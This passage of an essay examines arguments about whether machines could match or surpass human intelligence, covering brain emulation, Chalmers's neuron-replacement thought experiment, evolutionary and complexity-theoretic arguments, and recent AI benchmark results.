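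For the second premise, Chalmers argues that computers can simulate physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as we like, and that simulating all of a machine's smallest parts would emulate the machine. This is much better support for emulation being possible than for it being feasible. Nobody could build a computer that tracked every atom in a brain, or collect the data to start it. In practice the premise is true only if a far coarser model is good enough. Chalmers also argues that science keeps getting better at simulating biological machines and shows no sign of reaching a limit.

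The third premise is true almost by definition. An emulation approximately reproduces the brain's patterns of behaviour, and Chalmers stipulates that, for this argument, intelligence depends only on behaviour. Doubts about whether the copy would be conscious therefore do not affect the conclusion.

Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus both denied that a computer following rules could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain uses unusual quantum processes, engineers could build devices that use them too. This reply preserves the conclusion that an AI could match human thought, but it gives up the idea that the mind is a program that could run on ordinary hardware.

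Chalmers admits that emulation alone would stop at the human level, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it cleverer. To go further, engineers would have to run the copies faster, put many of them to work together, or alter them.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines replacing a brain gradually to ask whether a copy would be conscious. A tiny device attaches to one neuron, learns how it responds to every input, and takes its place. Other devices do the same until every neuron has been replaced. Each device sends its neighbours exactly the signals the old neuron would have sent, so the person behaves as before and reports no change.

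Chalmers thinks there are three possibilities for the person's consciousness.

- **It vanishes suddenly.** In that case, one replacement among some 86 billion, say the forty-billionth, would turn a full mental life into none at all. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely.
- **It fades.** At some stage the person might see only in black and white, or hear nothing, while sincerely describing a red sunset and a violin. People would be deeply out of touch with their own experience although their minds worked normally.
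- **It stays.** Chalmers considers this by far the most plausible.

David Chalmers concludes that consciousness is an "organizational invariant", meaning that any two systems with the same pattern of causes and effects have the same conscious states, whatever they are made of.

The weakest step is the case against fading. The person's reports stay the same because the thought experiment requires every signal to stay the same, so the reports are not evidence that the person's experience is unchanged. People can also be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after damage to the visual part of the brain insist that they can see. A defender can answer that these patients have damaged brains and often make other mistakes, whereas the person in the thought experiment reasons well. I think this makes fading strange but not impossible.

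The thought experiment also assumes that a perfect replacement is possible. Chalmers acknowledges that if a neuron's behaviour is not computable, no program can replace it. He has no settled view on the separate question of whether the final copy would be the same person as the original.

### What an emulation would need

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, was the first detailed plan for emulating a brain. It distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would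 probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event or report that it had no memory of it.

An emulation would require four things:

- a wiring map, or connectome, showing which neurons connect to which
- the properties of each cell and synapse (the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another), such as how strong the synapse is and whether it excites or inhibits
- a computer with enough memory and speed to run the model
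- a test of whether the model has succeeded

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed testing a brain model in increasingly demanding stages. A working model would first produce generic brain activity, such as the slow waves of sleep, then show the full range of behaviour and learning of its species, and then resemble one individual's brain more closely than anyone else's. They placed consciousness and personal identity last and did not try to say how to test for either.

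Sandberg and Bostrom argued that researchers could model a brain without understanding how the whole produces thought. Researchers would need to know the parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, and thought would emerge when the model ran. The hard question is how small the parts must be. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from whole brain regions down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most participants polled at the workshop chose the range from networks of firing neurons to models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

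A simulation of the brain at any level above the atom will work only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour does not depend on small-scale details. A laser has scale separation, since physicists can predict the beam without following each atom, but turbulent water does not. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if brains lack it, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

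An essay in The New Atlantis raises the same problem in terms of which physical properties of the brain a complete simulation could leave out. Engineers design computers so that a program never depends on the exact voltage in a transistor. Nobody designed the brain, so its mental processes may not separate so cleanly from its physical details.

### The state of emulation in 2025 and 2026

In 2008 the roundworm *C. elegans* was the only animal with a complete map of its neural wiring. The table, based mostly on Zanichelli and colleagues, shows researchers' progress by 2025.

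| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About ten complete | About half | Crawling in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80%, once a second | Holding position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete brains, male and female | Tens of thousands | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
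| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons | About a million | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny samples in patients | Trial runs with very simple neurons |

Making the maps has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Mapping a mouse brain would still be expensive. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging one would cost $200–300 million and having people correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Better software has since sharply reduced the correction work. For a human brain, the images alone would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte disks.

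Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a simplified mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. One modern chip is fast enough but has too little memory. On the same assumptions, a human brain would need about 1,200 times as much of each. The largest supercomputers have roughly that much, although moving signals between thousands of chips would slow the model down.

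The lack of data about living brains is much more serious. Researchers can preserve a dead brain and take years to map it, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect cell-by-cell recording of whole mammalian brains to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Emulating a human brain would therefore require working out what each cell does from its structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

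### Why the worm's map was not enough

Research on the worm *C. elegans* shows how hard it is to reproduce an animal's behaviour from the structure of its nervous system. In 1986, after fifteen years of work, John White and his colleagues published a map of the worm's nervous system, which has about 5,000 chemical synapses. Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does. On the website State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, one of the project's leaders expects sceptics to complain that there is "still no convincing digital worm".

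A wiring map of this kind leaves out most of what a modeller needs. It shows which neurons connect, but generally not how strongly, or whether a signal from one makes the other more or less active. Even if every connection had the same strength and could only excite or inhibit, a map with ten connections would fit 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different circuits. Real connections also vary in strength and speed, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's neurons.

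Some of the worm's signals do not travel along the mapped connections. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one by one and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often flowed differently from predictions based on the wiring, largely because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. These include more than 300 small signalling proteins called neuropeptides, some of which act within seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues found no model of the worm that includes them.

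The map may not describe any particular worm. White's team pieced it together from several animals, and later work suggests that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age.

The best recent model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a simulated body, which zigzags towards a chemical as a real worm does. Its builders adjusted the strengths of the connections until the model's activity matched recordings, rather than deriving them from the map. Many other settings might have matched equally well, so the result shows that a worm-like network can steer a worm-like body, but is much weaker evidence that the real worm steers the same way.

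Modellers have learned more from the structure of the fly's brain. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote Zanichelli's report, led a 2024 study that modelled a fly's brain by giving every neuron the same simple firing rule. The connections came from the map, and software inferred from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons take part in feeding. Wiring plus a little chemistry was evidently enough to model some simple circuits. But the model's connections never change, so it cannot learn, and it leaves out neuropeptides.

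By the 2008 plan's definition, this model is still a simulation, though people have been quick to call such models uploads. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites a Verge article from the same year headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer".

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen, though probably not for a few decades. Earlier projects are a reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 with about €1 billion. Both produced useful tools and data, but neither produced a working simulated brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so progress might be faster if more did. Researchers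 have recorded about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva for two hours and are now mapping the same brain, which will let them test how much of the activity the wiring predicts.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that computers will never match human intelligence, because they can run only mathematical models. They distinguish simple systems such as the planets, which a few equations describe, from complex systems such as the brain. A brain keeps changing its own parts and the ways they interact, depends on its whole history, and responds to an environment that has no fixed limits. They conclude that no equations we could write would capture it, and that no sample of its past behaviour would be a reliable guide to its future.

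Landgrebe and Smith therefore deny that a machine could be conscious, and also that it could behave intelligently, at least across the full human range. If they are right, the emulation argument fails at its second premise.

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan suggests two answers. First, an emulator would need equations only for the brain's parts, including the rules by which connections grow and change, and not for the whole brain. Second, it would not have to predict what a particular person will do. They note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different outcome. A copy would soon diverge from the original, but so would the original if its day were rerun with slightly different noise in its cells. The copy only has to stay within the range of what that person might have done, just as a weather model can produce realistic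 weather for a season three months ahead without being able to forecast a particular day.

These answers work only if there is scale separation. The evidence is mixed. Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision, but people remain recognisably themselves through fevers, alcohol and the loss of many brain cells, which suggests that most fine detail doesn't matter. Landgrebe and Smith also predicted that machines would not master human language. Language models, which do not copy a brain, have made that prediction much harder to believe.

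### Life and mind as information

Levin makes a broader objection in the interview on the Blog of the APA, where she argues that transhumanists think radical enhancement is feasible because they believe that living things and minds consist of information. She traces this view to the Second World War and its aftermath, and thinks it is close to being outdated. In her opinion, people have forgotten that words such as "code" and "program" are metaphors. Farman describes a strong version of the view, in which information makes up all matter, or at least can capture it, so that a mind could move from one material to another like a file.

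Levin disputes the claim that we already know enough to re-engineer people. She does not argue that machines cannot behave intelligently, and her objection does not directly concern machine consciousness.

The emulation argument does not need the strong version. A meteorologist can describe air pressure in numbers without believing that air consists of numbers, and an emulator likewise needs only to calculate how the parts of a brain affect one another. Farman reports the literary scholar Katherine Hayles's objection that transferring minds between materials brings back the old separation of mind from matter. But an upload would still depend on matter, just as a novel needs paper or a screen. Farman also cites the philosopher David Roden, who thinks that states in silicon might still be powerful minds of another kind, even if they could not be the same as states in a brain.

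Levin makes a stronger case against the idea that becoming posthuman requires no fundamental discoveries. She quotes the imaginary posthuman in Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", who assures humans that "all the needed materials are laid out in front of you". The worm illustrates what can go wrong when people treat a wiring diagram as the program. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation must include.

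### Searle's pipes

The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer might behave exactly like a person but denied that this would give it a mind. In his best-known thought experiment, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by looking up symbols in a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding.

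Searle applied the same reasoning to brain emulation. Suppose the man opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, copying the pattern of firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the network copies only the form of the brain's activity and not its power to produce a mind. He believed that a machine could think, since he considered the brain such a machine, but it would need the same causal powers as a brain, just as an artificial heart must pump blood. He denied that such a network would have understanding or consciousness, but not that it could behave intelligently.

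The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a person understands English though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

Searle also remarked that nobody gets wet from a computer simulation of a storm. Chalmers agrees, but notes that a simulated computer really is a computer. A simulation preserves properties that depend only on how a system is organised, and the question is whether consciousness is one of them. Chalmers thinks it is, because of his argument about replacing neurons. He adds that nobody can explain how silicon could produce experience, or how neurons do.

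### Seth on living brains

In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He calls this view biological naturalism, the name Searle gave his own position. Seth thinks that brains evolved to regulate the body and keep it alive, and that experience grows out of this regulation, beginning with emotion and the feeling of being a living body. He also doubts that a brain has anything like a program separate from its hardware, because what a neuron does depends on its chemistry and use of energy.

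Seth's reply to the thought experiment about replacing neurons is that some neurons may fire partly to clear waste from their own metabolism. A device that fully replaced such a neuron would also need a metabolism, and the result of replacing the neurons might be more like another living brain than a computer.

A defender can answer that the device needs only to fire at the same moments as the original neuron, whatever caused that neuron to fire. Chalmers includes the inner parts of cells in the copy wherever they affect how the brain works. Seth would then have to claim that metabolism matters to consciousness even when removing it changes nothing the brain does. That could be true, but no experiment on behaviour could show it.

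Seth argues only against machine consciousness, which he keeps separate from intelligence, and he does not claim to have proved it impossible. Chalmers expects that people would stop doubting machine consciousness once they had friends with partly artificial brains who talked and joked as before. Seth warns that we too readily see a mind in anything that talks like us.

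## Matching the human mind by machine without copying the brain

Engineers who built an intelligent machine from scratch would avoid most of the obstacles to brain emulation, such as having to record a living brain or know which details of a neuron matter. But they would have no working original to copy, so expecting them to succeed requires a different argument, which for a long time came mainly from evolution.

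### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers gives the argument two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can do it too within centuries. Unlike evolution, people can plan ahead, so they ought to do it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation with the time before aeroplanes, when birds, bats and insects had already shown that something heavier than air could fly.

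Chalmers accepts that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help or an enormous amount of luck. He therefore suggests specifying in both premises that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes it easier to believe that people could do the same, but the question of luck still has to be answered in the other premise, that evolution did produce intelligence this way.

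In a talk, he also proposed evolving intelligent programs in a virtual world. A 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking complained that he had confused natural selection, artificial selection and simulated evolution. The differences matter because natural selection has no goal, a dog breeder has one, and a programmer has to choose the goal and invent the world as well. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine what this means for the argument, distinguishing the plan of rerunning evolution on a computer from the looser inference that a problem can't be very hard if a blind process solved it.

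### Rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the cost of simulating all the nervous systems that evolution tried out. Insects dominate the count. About 10¹⁹ are alive at any time, and if each had a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons they would have 10²⁴ between them. Other animals might bring the total to 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations for each second of activity. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to perform

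10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations per second.

Their full range runs from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, depending on how detailed the model of neurons is. The fastest supercomputer in 2012, when they wrote, ran at 10¹⁶, and the fastest now run at a little over 10¹⁸. They assumed that computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century of improvement from 2012 would only just reach 10³¹, the bottom of the range.

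Engineers could evolve intelligence with far less computation than it would take to replicate natural evolution. They could leave out the contests between immune systems and parasites that made up much of natural evolution, and the mutations that keep recurring although they have always been fatal. Computers run on electricity, so they wouldn't need to evolve a metabolism. A programmer could also set a series of steadily harder puzzles, whereas in nature a cleverer animal often can't get the extra food it needs. Shulman and Bostrom say that such shortcuts might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, a range so wide that the size of the reduction is effectively unknown. But a programmer would have to simulate a world for the animals to evolve in, which nature already had. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a much simpler world would do.

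AI companies took another route. They train language models mostly by adjusting the connections in an artificial neural network until it predicts human writing well. By 2025 the largest training runs each took roughly 10²⁶ calculations, compared with about 3 × 10⁴⁴ for the simulated evolution above. But evolution had already produced the minds that did the writing, so the success of language models is not evidence that blind search alone would have produced similar abilities.

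### Luck that nobody could notice

Both versions of the argument assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. But even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced intelligent beings, those beings would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence were common. We therefore can't infer from our own existence whether intelligence is rare or common. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

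How much it matters depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom imagine God tossing a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

- **The Self-Sampling Assumption** is that you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers. After heads you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and after tails the chance was only 1%, so the probability of heads is 100/101.
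- **The Self-Indication Assumption** adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Before you know your room, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning the room number cancels this, and you are back to even odds.

Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption should be almost certain that intelligence can arise without a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ fluke, since there would otherwise be far fewer beings like us. The assumption favors this conclusion so strongly that hardly any biological evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom admit that many people will find this objectionable. By the same reasoning, anyone who gave the slightest chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it.

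Without that assumption we have to look at the details of evolution, and some of them are encouraging. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved learning, memory and the use of tools. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The selection effect guarantees only that we will find intelligence among our own ancestors, so finding it in other branches is evidence that those steps were not flukes. But human-level intelligence evolved only once, and the wormlike ancestor may have passed on some lucky feature that all these animals needed. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the ancestor already had.

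The Earth's timetable also limits how much luck our evolution is likely to have needed. A step in evolution is called hard here if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which the planet can support life. In a simple model, if *n* hard steps all happened in time, the chance that they were finished by a fraction *x* of that period is *xⁿ*. The Earth has used about 4.5 billion of perhaps 5.6 billion years, so *x* is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing this early is 0.8⁷, or 21%. With a hundred, it is about one in five billion, so there were probably only a few hard steps.

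This limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to a person who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, a lock that would normally take ten hours takes about as long as one that would normally take a million years, so we can't tell from the timing how hard each lock was. The model also implies that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Engineers who had matched a chimpanzee's mind would therefore probably have at most one step left that was hard for evolution, though that step could have been very hard.

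Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but don't refute it. They also point out that even if evolution didn't need much luck to produce human intelligence, the claim that engineers can produce it too is a separate premise that needs support from outside evolution.

### A proof that learning cannot succeed

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that engineers will fail to build a machine that matches the human mind, at least with their current approach of training it on human data. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, and so that a machine could in principle do it, but they deny that anyone could build the machine in practice.

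In one thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia works under much better conditions than real engineers do. Ingenia can collect any number of error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. A suitable program certainly exists. Ingenia only has to find, with some modest probability, a program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

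In the formal version, which they call AI-by-Learning, the engineer receives a size limit *K* and a way to draw samples from a distribution *D*. The task is to find a program *A* no longer than *K* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation described in *n* binary digits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those a person might show in *s*. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour by guessing, so it is 5% if 5 behaviours out of 100 are human-like. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than some power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². The engineer's probability of finding such a program may shrink in the same way.

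Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, which means that the number of steps any method needs to solve it grows extremely fast with *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run the slower method.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw as many examples as you like, each a string of binary digits labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different. That puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method and most experts think none exists.

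Now suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the puzzle's examples, test the program it produced on fresh examples, repeat this many times and keep the best program. If the best program clearly beats a coin, a perfect one must exist. If not, none does. The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and since no fast solution exists, neither does the learning method. (Strictly speaking, computer scientists have not proved that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. They have not settled the closely related P versus NP question either, so the result is as safe as that widely held conjecture.)

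Van Rooij and colleagues reject claims that human-level machine intelligence is inevitable, which would require a tractable way to build it, because they argue that there is none. They conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but fails careful ones. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if engineers could quickly make and join the pieces, they could quickly make the whole.

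### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found that the problem van Rooij and colleagues prove hard differs from the one they describe. They describe *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof *D* can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, because the argument depends on giving the learning method the puzzle's examples. A method that learned well from human examples might fail on the puzzle's, and then the proof's contradiction would not arise.

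Arbitrary data can be very hard to learn to predict. A cryptographic hash function, for example, is a short program that turns any text into a string of digits that looks random. You could study a million texts with their strings and still only be able to guess the string for the next one. Human behaviour has far more structure. People's replies to "good morning" are fairly predictable, and chess players follow the rules of chess.

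Guerzhoy notes that the mathematics would be the same if we replaced human behaviour with photograph labels. The proof would then show that computers cannot learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of pictures that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. It would even show that they cannot learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. On his account, van Rooij and colleagues actually prove that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. The no-free-lunch theorems prompted a similar answer, that a learner only has to cope with the world we live in.

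Guerzhoy also considers ways to repair the proof. Van Rooij has stressed that the distribution is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample it efficiently, but a hash function meets that condition. Another possible repair is to argue that people with pen and paper can follow any procedure, so some human behaviour is as unpredictable as a hash. Guerzhoy replies that learning becomes much easier if people write down their steps and the data include them. Without the steps, the learner faces a problem like cracking a cipher without the key, which nobody expected a machine to do. He also rejects the claim that Ingenia's ideal conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the real difficulty. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with any distribution makes it harder.

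He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Every learning method has an inductive bias, meaning that it picks up some kinds of pattern more readily than others, and nobody may ever find a method whose bias suits human thought. To prove that nobody will, someone would first have to define "human-like" mathematically. As things stand, the theorem is not a good reason to think that machines cannot learn to match people.

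Computer scientists are used to distinguishing the hardest cases of a problem from the ones people care about. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) says that AI has brought most of the good things people once expected from a proof that P = NP, while secret codes remain unbroken. People who design codes choose hard cases on purpose, whereas most other problems aren't set by an opponent.

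### What machines could do by autumn 2026

FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched its hardest group, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026, then solved the one problem no AI had solved. The two sets differ because the June update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Even so, faulty questions could explain only part of the rise in scores.

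The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that people find easy and computers find hard. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small interactive environments, all of which people can solve. At its release in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparison with other models and says it is not claiming that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

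METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. METR had also corrected its method in March, which cut recent estimates by up to 20%. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks all have a clear goal and a result that a computer can check, so the horizon does not mean that the model can do two days of anybody's job.

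These abilities did not improve together. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, yet the same model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. It would be very odd to meet a programmer who could do a day and a half of skilled work but could not solve simple games that other people solve. Astra had closed much of that gap by September, but other gaps remain. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes agents that took on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

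Chalmers warned in 2010 that abilities that go together in people might not go together in machines, and that a measure of intelligence might track the capacity to calculate better than the capacity for wisdom. His first premise requires a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. Current systems are far better than the average human at mathematics and worse at some other things, so whether they already qualify depends on how much weight each ability gets.

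### Able or human-like

These scores would not persuade van Rooij and colleagues, who expect careful tests to show that AI systems differ from people in kind. They write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. It is hard to see what result could count against this claim, since they can always attribute an AI's success to a weak test.

What counts as human-like is also less fixed than their formal problem suggests. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science (2025)*, which urges researchers to study minds in lifelike settings, cites an experiment in which people judged a trolley problem very differently in virtual reality than on paper. A machine that had learned from what people write about a dilemma might match their answers on paper but not their answers in virtual reality.

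But superintelligence doesn't require a machine to resemble people. As Chalmers notes, a system that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. A program that perfectly imitated the best human chess players would lose to an ordinary chess engine, which often plays moves that no person would consider. A repaired version of the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues would rule out the imitator but not the engine. It would still matter for social skills, where a machine has to predict how people will react.

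### Predictions that failed and predictions that stand

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) lists confident statements that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go. Machines have done both. The Go example is slightly unfair, because in the 1997 newspaper article Fox cites, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said only that it might take a hundred years or longer, though it took less than nineteen.

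The 2009 post on Rationally Speaking argued that the problem was clearly not computing power, given how far computers were from being intelligent. Chalmers also thought the main obstacle was software, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. Researchers have since found better algorithms, but much of the progress came from running learning methods with vastly more data and computing power. His forecast has not yet failed, but it looks much less safe than it did.

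Optimists have also made predictions that failed. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Nearly seventy years later, machines still don't handle that range. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about the dangers of AI, predicted in 1996 that the singularity would arrive by 2021.

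Some sceptical claims have not been refuted. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collected many of them in 2023, including that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away and that nobody can see how to get from present methods to general intelligence. No superintelligence exists to disprove either claim, but anyone who expects it to take centuries now has to explain why progress as fast as that of 2025 and 2026 would stop. The writer Erik Larson thinks, more specifically, that general intelligence needs abductive inference, which means guessing the best explanation for what one sees, and that computer scientists don't know how to produce it.

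Fox thinks that machines, however intelligent they become, will never break the laws of physics or compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. He argues that these two limits are equivalent. A quantum computer can simulate any physical system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take enormously longer. So no physical device can compute more than an ordinary computer could with unlimited time and memory. Brains are physical devices too, so this limit gives people no advantage over machines.

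### A successor or a changed human

A machine that surpassed people in practically every field would be posthuman in Bostrom's broad sense, but its existence alone would not make any human posthuman. Similarly, a crane can lift more than any weightlifter without making anyone stronger.

Chalmers expects enhancement to lead towards machines in any case. A brain with implants would still have a biological core, which would limit its speed and perhaps its design. He thinks people would eventually either do without that core or build wholly new systems. Someone who gave up the core gradually could at least hope to remain the same person, but building a wholly new system would not give anyone that hope.

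Some enthusiasts welcome the prospect of machines taking over. Moravec was cheerful about it in *Mind Children* (1988), which described future machines as humanity's offspring. Present AI systems fit this comparison better than the robots of the 1980s did, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing and in that sense inherit human culture. But transhumanists promised longer lives and better minds to people who are alive now, and the success of these machines would not by itself provide either.

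Chalmers also mentions an in-between case, in which someone's surroundings become so sophisticated that the person and the tools form an "extended mind" far more capable than the person alone. People with a superintelligent assistant might claim to be posthuman on these grounds. The claim seems right for a mathematician who works through the assistant's proof and comes to see why the theorem is true. It seems weaker when the proof is too long for anyone to read, because the mathematician then learns that the theorem is true without understanding it any better.

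## The argument that human-level minds would build superintelligent ones

Most writers who expect human-level machines to lead to superintelligence rely on Good's 1965 argument that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

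Chalmers fills in a step that Good skipped. Suppose human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence and the best machine they can design scores 110. That machine is a better designer than they are, so its best design should score more than 110. But it could score 110.1, and its successor 110.11. Good gave a reason to expect each machine to improve on the last, but he assumed the improvements would add up to something large.

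### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

He expects AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. His arguments from brain emulation and evolution support only the first of these steps.

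Chalmers argues that human-level AI would lead to smarter-than-human AI (AI+) if we build it with an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, because programmers who have a working learning algorithm can usually refine it and run it for longer. Language models have improved in this way, which supports his argument. One could object that humans happen to be at a peak of intelligence, or that our ability to create minds runs out at exactly our own level, but either would be a strange coincidence.

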